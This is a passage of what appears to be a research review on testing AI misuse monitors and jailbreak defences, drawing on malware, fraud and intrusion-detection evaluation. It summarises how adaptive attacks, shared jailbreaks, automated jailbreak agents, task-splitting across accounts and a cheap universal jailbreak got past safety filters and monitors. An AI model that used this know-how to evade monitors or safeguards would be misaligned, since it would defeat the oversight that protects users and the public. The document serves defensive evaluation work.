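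*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that two features of the tests had inflated these scores. Some test sets consisted mostly of malware, although estimates of its real share among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Researchers had also mixed apps from different dates, so a detector could be trained on newer apps than those it was tested on. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a detector trained on one member of a family can usually recognise others. In real use, it also encounters families that didn't exist when it was trained.

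The researchers measured these effects on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, with either 10% or 90% malware in both the training and the test data. For the realistic version, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Test conditions | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% malware, mixed dates | 0.98 | 0.97 |
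| 90% malware, training on older apps only | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 10% malware, mixed dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% malware, training on older apps only | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Drebin's original tests resembled the third row, so realistic conditions reduced its score from 0.91 to 0.58. MaMaDroid's original tests resembled the first row, so its score fell from 0.97 to 0.32.

The two problems also interact, because a high share of malware in the test set can hide the effect of the dates. With 90% malware, a program that flags every app would score 0.95, so even a bad detector can score well. Correcting the dates barely changes MaMaDroid's score on this test, which could mislead a researcher into thinking that the detector works well on new malware. With 10% malware, flagging every app scores only 0.18, and the effect of the dates becomes obvious.

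Realistic conditions also changed the ranking. To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues averaged each one's monthly F1 scores, using the formula

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)]/2,

where F(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Over two years, a deep-learning detector scored 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. MaMaDroid would have come first according to the best scores in the original papers. Drebin was better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so a company that retrained its detector often might still prefer Drebin.

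Even the realistic test was probably too easy. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, which make up about 13% of the collection they drew from and probably include many of the hardest cases.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the main experiment in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps and four years of test data. Under realistic conditions, Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and the deep-learning detector's from 0.84 to 0.36. The inflation appeared again, but this is not an independent replication because several researchers worked on both studies. This time, the deep-learning detector was clearly worse than Drebin under realistic conditions, perhaps because of the longer test period or the smaller set of app features. Testing under realistic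 conditions can show that a published ranking is unreliable, but the new ranking may not hold for every period either.

Kan and colleagues also studied Windows programs and PDF files, where malware changed less over time, so the size of the drop for Android apps is a poor estimate of the drop for a jailbreak monitor. Tests of jailbreak monitors could easily have the same problem with dates, however. If a developer trains a monitor on some jailbreaks from a public collection and tests it on others, many test cases may share a template with something in the training data. Testers can reduce this problem by using only jailbreaks that appeared after the developer finished training the monitor, and by keeping all variants of one template on the same side of the split.

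The share of malicious cases in a test set affects a monitor's measured precision but not attack success rates, which testers calculate from attacks alone. When Pendlebury and colleagues increased the share of malware in their test data, recall stayed the same and precision rose, because there were fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and innocent requests will therefore make a monitor look far more precise than it would be in use.

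### The argument over gradients

Attackers who can see inside a model can calculate its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output. Many researchers test machine-learning systems with attacks that use gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a position paper by academics and industry researchers, argues that real attackers mostly use simpler methods, and that security companies have therefore given little priority to defences against gradient attacks.

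Apruzzese and colleagues support this with three cases. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which don't need machine learning, and the early layers can block most attacks. A commercial detector of phishing pages failed mainly because of ordinary changes to web pages that its developers hadn't foreseen. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients against it, and attackers could get past it with simple tricks that have existed for decades. In the third case, a 2021 contest to disguise phishing pages, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit its solutions. The researchers conclude that an attack that needs few queries may still take a lot of time, so testers should count human effort as well.

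They also reviewed the papers on such attacks from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found that researchers often used the same label for different attackers. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker had no related data to practise on, while in another the attacker already had models trained for the same task. Their costs would be very different, so the label can't replace a list of what the attacker has.

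The survey by Grosse and colleagues also suggests that gradient attacks are rarely practical, since few participants reported systems that gave outsiders the access these attacks need. Limited access can also weaken attacks that use only queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, but finds these attacks less effective against real cloud services.

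The evidence that attackers don't use gradients is weaker than the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests. They acknowledge that attackers may use gradients without anyone being able to prove it. A disguised file or web page doesn't necessarily reveal how its author found the disguise. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence that attackers use gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search for cases.

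Testing with gradients may also be worthwhile even if real attackers never use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used GCG, a gradient search first developed to attack language models. GCG uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, tries many of them and keeps the best. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow almost the same procedure by trying changes at random. If so, a gradient attack lets testers quickly find weaknesses that a real attacker could find more slowly.

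This reply is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about how attackers would search. A random search may take far more effort, and an attacker with a limited budget might never find the weakness that way. Gradient search results can also mislead testers about attackers who use other methods. A tester who tried only gradient search on the two Qwen3 models would have concluded that safety training made the model easier to break, although it helped against rewriting and templates.

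Researchers usually test a model by altering inputs and counting how many it still classifies correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raises a related doubt: it is unclear how this test applies to deployed systems, where attackers have other options. Someone attacking a chatbot, for example, can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. A tester who attacks the model without its filters and account checks tests only one layer of the defence. If account checks stop 90% of attackers and the model refuses half of the remaining requests, 5% of requests would succeed, but a test of the model alone would show a 50% success rate.

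The argument for leaving gradient attacks out of a test set is weakest for open-weight language models, because anyone who downloads one can calculate its gradients cheaply. If attackers still don't use gradients, it is probably because fine-tuning the model or falsely claiming permission is easier. They could switch to gradients if developers found a way to block those methods, so gradient search belongs in a test of an open-weight model even though nobody has recorded attackers using it. For a closed chatbot, a random search such as Best-of-N is a more realistic test, because an attacker needs only an account and enough money to keep sending requests.

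## Testing monitors when attacks are rare: evidence from fraud and intrusion detection

A test of a monitor needs realistic harmless traffic as well as realistic attacks, because most of the traffic a monitor checks is harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests, about 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

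### False alarms and the base rate

The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's precision,

P = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f),

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. A tester can measure d and f on separate collections of malicious and harmless requests, but π depends on who uses the service.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. If a detector flags all 20 intrusion records but also 0.1% of the harmless ones, only about 2% of its alarms are real. For two-thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

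When attacks are rare, detecting more of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. On Axelsson's network, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases that share from 1.4% to 2%. Then cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% increases it to 17%. Axelsson therefore called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor, and expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

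Whether low precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If reviewers spend five minutes on each alarm in the opening example, they need about nine hours for every malicious request they find. That could be worth the money if the requests are about biological weapons, but not if they are for spam. A company can also accept more false alarms if the monitor only blocks one reply than if it closes the account.

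Axelsson's base rate and the one in the opening example are both assumptions. The true rate must vary a lot with the kind of harm, so it makes sense to report precision at several base rates.

Measuring very low false-alarm rates also takes a lot of harmless traffic. Ruling out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless requests without a flag, just as ruling out a 1% attack success rate takes about 300 attacks without a success. An AI company has that many harmless requests in its logs, but an outside evaluator usually doesn't. Outside evaluators may therefore find it easier to imitate attacks than ordinary traffic.

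### What card companies know about their own errors

Payment card companies have a similar problem, with a higher base rate. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, studied more than 75 million online transactions by European cardholders, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. The larger of its two data sets averages roughly 180,000 transactions a day. The researchers and the company that supplied the data agreed to assume that the company's investigators could check 100 cards a day.

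They therefore scored detectors mainly by card precision, the share of checked cards that are fraudulent. If investigators check 100 cards and 40 are fraudulent, the card precision is 40%. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the best possible score was 50%, so the detector achieved 80% of the best possible score.

Researchers more often report the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fraud above a random genuine transaction. The two measures can rank detectors differently. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one detector only on cards that investigators had recently checked. It found more fraud among its top alerts than a detector trained on older labels for all transactions, but it had by far the worst AUC. Investigators only have time to check the few cards at the very top of the ranking, while the AUC mostly reflects how the detector ranks everything else.

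The investigators' results are a biased sample because they cover only cards that the detector flagged. Other labels arrive late, because a cardholder may dispute a payment weeks afterwards and the company only eventually treats undisputed payments as genuine. The experiments assumed a delay of 7 or 15 days. An idealised detector that had the true label of every recent transaction did better on every measure than one whose labels were a week old.

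Importance weighting, the usual correction for an unrepresentative sample, made the detector worse here. The transactions most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked, so they got the smallest weights and the detector learned less from them. The correction worked when the researchers picked training cases at random from transactions above €500. It can therefore fail when the detector being corrected also selected the sample.

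AI companies get even less feedback about the attacks they miss. A cardholder can spot a fraudulent charge on a bank statement and report it, but the victim of a phishing message never sees the chat in which someone wrote it. Checking random conversations that the monitor didn't flag is little help either. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers who read 10,000 of them would find at most 0.1 malicious ones on average. To estimate a detection rate, a company has to plant labeled attacks, and the estimate's accuracy then depends on how realistic those attacks are.

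Precision can also change while the detector stays the same. In the card data, alerts were most precise in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and much less precise in October 2014, which had the fewest. If a company's alerts become more precise, the cause may be a better monitor or just more fraud.

Error counts can also mislead because frauds differ in size. A detector that catches 90 frauds of €20 each and misses ten of €5,000 each has caught 90% of the frauds but only 3.5% of the money. Many researchers therefore treat the cost of a missed fraud as proportional to the transaction amount. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that detectors trained this way may raise too many false alarms for investigators to handle. Weighting missed cases of AI misuse in a similar way would require estimates of harm, which are much less certain than transaction amounts.

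### Fraudsters who respond to a new rule

Another weakness of old records as test data is that they show what fraudsters did under the old rules. A bank can test a new rule on last year's transactions to see how many of those frauds the rule would have caught, but fraudsters may change their methods once it is in force.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes detection as a game between a detector and an adversary, each with costs and rewards. The adversary changes a message only if the change costs less than getting the message through is worth. In the paper's spam experiments, a message that got through was worth 20 units and each changed word cost one, so a spammer would make at most 20 changes.

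One study tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. After the spammers made the best changes their resources allowed, it missed all 481. A filter designed to account for those changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

The result depended on what the spammers could change. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed only changes that roughly preserved a message's meaning, the standard filter missed 408 messages instead of 481. The filter that expected changes missed 164, more than it missed when spammers were less restricted. A tester who wants to predict performance after a rule change therefore needs to know which changes attackers can make, as well as how many.

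These results assume opponents with complete information. The spammers knew exactly how the standard filter worked, and the improved filter was given the spammers' costs. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that attackers on a network usually know far less, because outsiders can't see an intrusion detector's decisions. In their experiments, regularly retraining the detector on new data also weakened attacks, even though the new data contained no examples of those attacks.

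A chatbot falls in between. Its users can see when it refuses, but they can't see a flag that only sends their conversation to a reviewer. Testers should treat a monitor that blocks replies and one that flags silently as separate cases, because they give an attacker different information.

The card study gives some idea of how much worse a detector performs when transaction patterns change. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined transactions from non-consecutive months to create ten sudden changes. Card precision fell by 12.5% for a detector trained only on delayed labels and by 7.7% for one that also learned separately from investigators' recent checks. These drops can't be attributed to the fraudsters' response alone, because customers' habits and the number of fraudulent cards also differed between the months. Records from one company also can't show what fraudsters would have done if it had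 used a different detector.

Some AI monitors now change quickly too. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's automated system can retrain its monitor for a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Over two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The 16 to 24 hours seem to start once staff have confirmed the threat, so an attacker could have much longer in total.

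Each round of this retraining uses roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, which is reasonable for training a monitor. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also trained on balanced samples, but they tested on the full stream of transactions, with fraud at its natural rate. This avoids the kind of inflated score that *TESSERACT* exposed.

### False alarms among real users

Anthropic has published results from real users for its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a later version flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a trial run in the background.

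A filter's flag rate includes real misuse as well as false alarms, but it still limits the share of flags that can be real. If one exchange in 100,000 is malicious and the filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, at most 2% of its flags can be real, even if it catches every malicious exchange. If one in 10,000 is malicious, the limit is 20%. Outsiders who don't know the base rate of misuse can't tell which limit is closer to the true one.

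Anthropic measured robustness separately, by paying people to attack the filters. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on one earlier design, and two in 226,000 attempts on its replacement. Anthropic describes the replacement as more robust, with about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt. But if the two designs were equally robust, the second would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

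Measuring false alarms on real users and robustness with skilled attackers is sound, because neither group can stand in for the other. But the results report vulnerabilities per attempt, which don't show what share of ordinary malicious users the filters catch, so nobody can calculate precision from them. The paid attackers also underrepresent the most capable ones. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

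That version worked in two stages. A classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, which made the final decision. If the first stage passes on nearly all malicious exchanges, their share rises from, say, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 in the traffic that reaches the second. The effect on false alarms depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second classifier alone would flag 0.1% of all harmless exchanges. The combined rate is 0.01% if the stages' mistakes are unrelated, but it stays at 0.1% if the first stage passes on every harmless exchange that the second would flag. Measuring the combined rate therefore requires running the whole system on real traffic.

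An average over all users can also hide a monitor's poor performance on one group. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, says that the people who ask for help with cybersecurity are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. It counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and it uses four versions of a request on the same topic to check that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

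Suppose security work makes up 1% of harmless traffic, and a monitor flags 5% of it but only 0.01% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate is only about 0.06%, but about five-sixths of the false alarms fall on security workers. A test made up only of harmless security questions would give a rate of 5%, which greatly overstates how often the monitor disrupts users overall. Testers should include both kinds of harmless traffic and report the two rates separately.

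### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single request. Before a bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, the bomber asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A monitor that flagged every question about fireworks would be useless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue for monitors that judge a user's whole history.

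A company can raise a monitor's precision by judging accounts instead of requests. In a hypothetical case, a million accounts each send 100 requests. One request in 100,000 is malicious, and all 1,000 malicious requests come from 50 accounts that send 20 each. The monitor from the opening example would raise about 100,000 false alarms. If the company instead reviews only accounts with at least three flagged requests, and the monitor's mistakes are independent, it will review about 155 harmless accounts and nearly all 50 malicious ones. Precision rises from below 1% to 24% with the same monitor.

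In practice, the monitor's mistakes aren't independent, because a harmless toxicologist may trigger it every day. If just one account in a thousand belongs to someone like this, the company has to review another 1,000 harmless accounts, and precision falls to about 4%. Testing this kind of monitor therefore requires the complete histories of real harmless users. Imaginary users assembled from randomly chosen harmless requests would leave out people like the toxicologist and make the monitor look about six times as precise.

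Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built simulated users by combining separate requests, with 10 to 400 requests per user. For the harmful requests, they wanted questions that safe models refuse and weak models can't answer, and only about 1% of 4,800 candidates passed their filters. Their monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with one judge and from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller one. Precision fell when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a malicious user's history.

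The harmless requests in this test came from exam-style questions about hazardous subjects that leading models will answer. They are harder to distinguish from misuse than ordinary requests, so the monitor might raise fewer false alarms in real use. They are also much less varied, and the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle requests from a novelist or a pest controller.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors recognise this kind of misuse in time. Part of their benchmark has 582 conversations in which a user splits a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, and 583 conversations that are harmless. In each harmful conversation they marked a window, typically ten messages long, that starts when the AI agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only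 if its first alarm fell inside the window. The monitors they proposed had an AUC of 0.95 on these conversations, but every monitor they tested was poor at timing its alarm.

Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. They therefore reject the F1 score, which changes with the proportion of misuse in the test set, and report the detection rate when false alarms are limited to 10% of harmless conversations. That limit is 200 times the flag rate of Anthropic's later filter and far too high for a large public service. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were misuse, a monitor with perfect detection and 10% false alarms would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The benchmark also has too few harmless conversations (583) to establish a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%.

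### Misuse spread over many accounts

One account's history is not enough to catch an attacker who uses several. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built attacks that divide a hacking task among accounts, so that each account handles only a small part. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor caught essentially all attacks that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of the divided ones.

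Their own monitor scores each request separately, then groups similar requests from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the relevant conversations together. The monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors did, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

To test it, they hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, taken from public records of coding agents and web chats. The new monitor's advantage persisted but shrank as the harmless traffic grew. It might not hold for services where harmless conversations outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one, a ratio the researchers didn't test. They also counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused any of its requests, but counted false alarms per harmless conversation, so the two rates can't be used directly to calculate precision.

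The table shows how much the precision of the monitor from the opening example, with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, would vary with the proportion of attacks used in each study.

| Source of the mixture | Malicious share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues, split requests | 50% | 99.9% |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, less harmless traffic | 1 in 11 | 98.9% |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, more harmless traffic | 1 in 101 | 90% |
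| Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, card transactions | 0.2% | 64% |
| Axelsson, log records | 2 in 100,000 | 1.8% |
| Opening example | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

### Whether the attackers are realistic

The tests of divided misuse resemble real attacks in one important respect. Some of the attackers in Cisco Talos's prompt logs split up risky jobs, and so did the group behind the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, Anthropic uncovered that campaign, which had about thirty targets, by combining evidence from separate sessions.

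The attackers' goals and resources are less realistic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used exercises from hacking contests and treated them as forbidden, although students do such exercises legitimately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology, while someone planning an attack would need help with practical work. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools. None of the three groups based its mix of attacks on an estimate of how often real attackers use each method, and threat reports could supply only a rough one.

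These tests are more useful for comparing monitors than for predicting how many attackers a company will catch. To predict that, a company could plant realistic attacks in a copy of its own traffic, keeping each harmless user's history intact, and run the monitor on all of it. It could plant several hundred attacks, since planting them at the true base rate would leave too few to measure detection. It could measure the detection and false alarm rates separately, and use them to calculate precision for base rates from, say, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. For the monitor in the opening example, precision would fall from 47% to 0.09% over that range.

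## Attackers who adapt, share methods and automate

A company that plants realistic attacks in its own traffic has to copy them from attackers it already knows about. By the time it acts on the results, those attackers may have studied its defence, downloaded somebody else's method or given the work to an AI agent. A test that limits attackers to the resources they have today would then set the limit too low. Some researchers argue that testers should set no limit and assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, as cryptographers normally do. Their argument is the most serious objection to basing test sets on attackers' resources.

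### Defences that fail against attackers who study them

The best evidence for the objection comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

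The researchers used gradient search, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an automated search that rewrites its own best attempts, and human contestants. With each method, the attacker repeatedly tries attacks, sees how well they did and revises the best ones. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

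| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

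Fixed attacks from a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those attacks had worked on earlier models, and developers often build a defence using similar examples. When they do, a low success rate mostly shows that the defence stops familiar attacks. Other developers ran automated attacks, but with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence.

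In an attack on a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacking model's first attempts nearly all failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of how Data Sentinel operates. A tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defence was robust.

Some of these attackers had advantages that few real ones have. The trained attacker used a private model with no safety training and made 32 separate runs of five tries at each case. When attacking the filters, the automated search could see their confidence scores, which a commercial service would rarely reveal. The contest had more than 500 human contestants and counted a challenge as beaten if any of them beat it. By that measure they beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of a subset that both attempted. Still, the contest offered only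 $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge, so a crowd like this isn't necessarily expensive.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. In their view, a defence that fails after a cluster of processors has run for 24 hours isn't truly secure. At the $2.50 an hour per processor assumed earlier, running 100 processors for a day would cost $6,000. That is six times the novice's budget in the earlier profile and less than 1% of the criminal group's. Such a defence would be nearly worthless against the group, but it could stop a novice who had to pay for the attack without help.

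Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the same results differently. They think the original tests overestimated robustness by not properly accounting for the attacker's effort. Both groups have a good case against fixed lists of attacks, but the results are much stronger evidence for letting attackers adapt within their budgets than for abolishing the budgets. With MELON, knowing the defence raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how much that one resource helps.

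### Finding a jailbreak and using one

The novice who can't afford that $6,000 attack may still be able to use it for free. If an expert finds a jailbreak and publishes it, thousands of people who couldn't have found it themselves can use it. The novice's test set therefore shouldn't leave out an attack just because the profile sets the novice's skill too low to develop it.

In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through its developer's own service. The model refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. But a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unmodified on every request and took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time. Two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all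 its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could still give competent answers.

A curated test could easily have missed this. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, gave the same model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, based on published benchmarks. The tests used different requests and judges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark score would have been a poor guide to the risk from people who copy jailbreaks from social media.

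The novice's success rate depends on whether a working method is available:

novice's success rate = ℓ·s₁ + (1 − ℓ)·s₀,

where ℓ is the probability that the novice has the method, s₁ the success rate with it and s₀ the success rate without it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, s₁ was 100% and s₀ was zero for plain requests. A novice who knows no other method therefore succeeds with probability ℓ, and the most important thing to estimate is how easily jailbreaks spread.

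A working method becomes public as soon as one of the people who found it publishes it. If m people find the method independently and each has a probability q of publishing it, the chance that it becomes public is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. If each finder has a 5% chance of publishing, that chance is 79% with 30 finders and 40% with ten. The pool of people who attack leading models has shrunk, but Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, so the number of finders could grow again.

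Sharing a jailbreak helps attackers less once developers know about it, because developers can then block it. Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques in their toolkit because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated prompts. The underlying idea often still works, but attackers then need enough skill to write a new version.

The number of people who benefit from a leak therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose 20 new people a day start using a leaked jailbreak. If the developer blocks it after three days, 60 people will have used it. If the model has open weights, as DeepSeek's models do, the developer could fix the problem in its next model but can't change the copies people already have, so 7,300 people could use the jailbreak within a year.

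### AI agents that do an attacker's work

People without an expert's skill can reuse attacks that others share, and automation also lets them produce new ones. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver had four ordinary reasoning models, which plan before they answer, try to jailbreak nine other models. Each attacking model received written instructions and a harmful goal, then conversed with its target for up to ten turns without further help.

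At least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings fully succeeded on 68 of the 70 goals, or 97%. This is the success rate for someone who can try every attacker on every target. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave a fully harmful answer on only 2.9% of the goals, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The choice of attacker mattered about as much. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the goals, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. Sending the goals directly almost never worked, so the attacking models supplied skill that the user would otherwise have needed.

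Hagendorff and colleagues also tested a defence that added a fixed warning to every message the target received. With the warning in place, only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 produced a fully harmful answer. DeepSeek-R1 could react during a conversation, but the researchers don't report rewriting its instructions to get around the warning. Given what happened to the 12 published defences, the warning needs a stronger test.

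AI companies can build better attackers than these. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. A year earlier, the people in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues had beaten the automated search. The two comparisons used different targets and different amounts of human effort, so we can't use them to measure how much automated attackers improved over that year. There is reason to expect further improvement, because an attacker built on a language model becomes more capable as the underlying models do, according to OpenAI's account of protecting its Atlas browser.

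Developers also benefit from these attackers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on direct prompt injections a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. About 3.8% of stronger injections still succeeded, so a persistent attacker would probably get through.

AI agents can also improve the attack software. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on Claude developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by combining known ideas. These attacks require access to the model's internals, so they matter most for open-weight models. Simply tuning the settings of existing methods also made them considerably better, as it did with the password-cracking tools, and an agent can now do the tuning.

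#### A $330 attack and its hidden costs

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* announced the automated attack technique that Timm and colleagues left out of their tests. The technique found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. With some extra prompting, this jailbreak raised the average score on harmful biology questions from 0% to 68%. People had previously spent thousands of hours attacking the same filters, with only one complete success. A jailbreak for GPT-5's input filter cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries.

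A novice can afford $330, but money is a small part of what the attack requires. UK AISI spent months developing the technique, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute also withheld the code and some details, so others can't just download the attack.

The tests also ran on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The earlier formula for the price of a call can roughly estimate how much bans would add to the cost. With the same invented values, a 5% chance of a ban per call and $10 for a new account, 660,000 queries would use up 33,000 accounts and cost an extra $330,000, a thousand times the published price. If only one call in a thousand led to a ban, the extra cost would be $6,600. Whether a novice, a criminal group or only a state could afford the attack therefore depends mainly on how well the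 developer detects repeated suspicious requests. UK AISI recommends monitoring that looks for such patterns across many requests.

#### Agents that break into systems

Automation also changes what an attacker can do after getting past a model's safeguards. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested AI agents on a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Agents coordinated by software cost $2.68 to $3.63 per confirmed security finding. The study estimated that a junior human tester would need 8 to 16 hours for similar coverage, at 10 to 21 times the agents' total cost. The study did not time a human tester, and real networks are usually harder to break into.

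One version of Claude produced 31 confirmed findings with the coordinating software and 18 without it, and each finding cost more than twice as much without it. An attacker's profile should therefore specify the tools as well as the model.

Shankar (2026) came closer to a real attack in *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, where he had about 100 agents try to hack his own online accounts. In five hours they got into five accounts, but not his email, password manager or bank. He used open-weight models altered to stop refusing, because jailbreak prompts for commercial chatbots didn't work reliably over long hacking tasks. So a jailbreak that counts as universal on single questions may be much less useful to a hacker than its success rate suggests.

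These results are a good reason to add an AI attacker to the novice's profile, although they don't make the novice equivalent to a state. Someone with an automated attacker needs less skill but still needs accounts, computing power, the right software and the ability to tell whether the answers are correct.

### Limits with a margin and an expiry date

Evaluators can answer much of the worst-case objection without assuming an unlimited attacker. First, they can record separately what each attack requires from the person who develops it and from someone who obtains it ready-made. For the DeepSeek-V4-Pro jailbreak, the second person needs 15 minutes. If a method isn't public yet, the tester can still test it as if a novice had it and report the result separately, as the success rate to expect after a leak.

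The second change is a safety margin for gradual improvement. If the cost of a given attack halves every h months and people will rely on the result for T months, the tester should multiply the attacker's budget by

2^(T/h).

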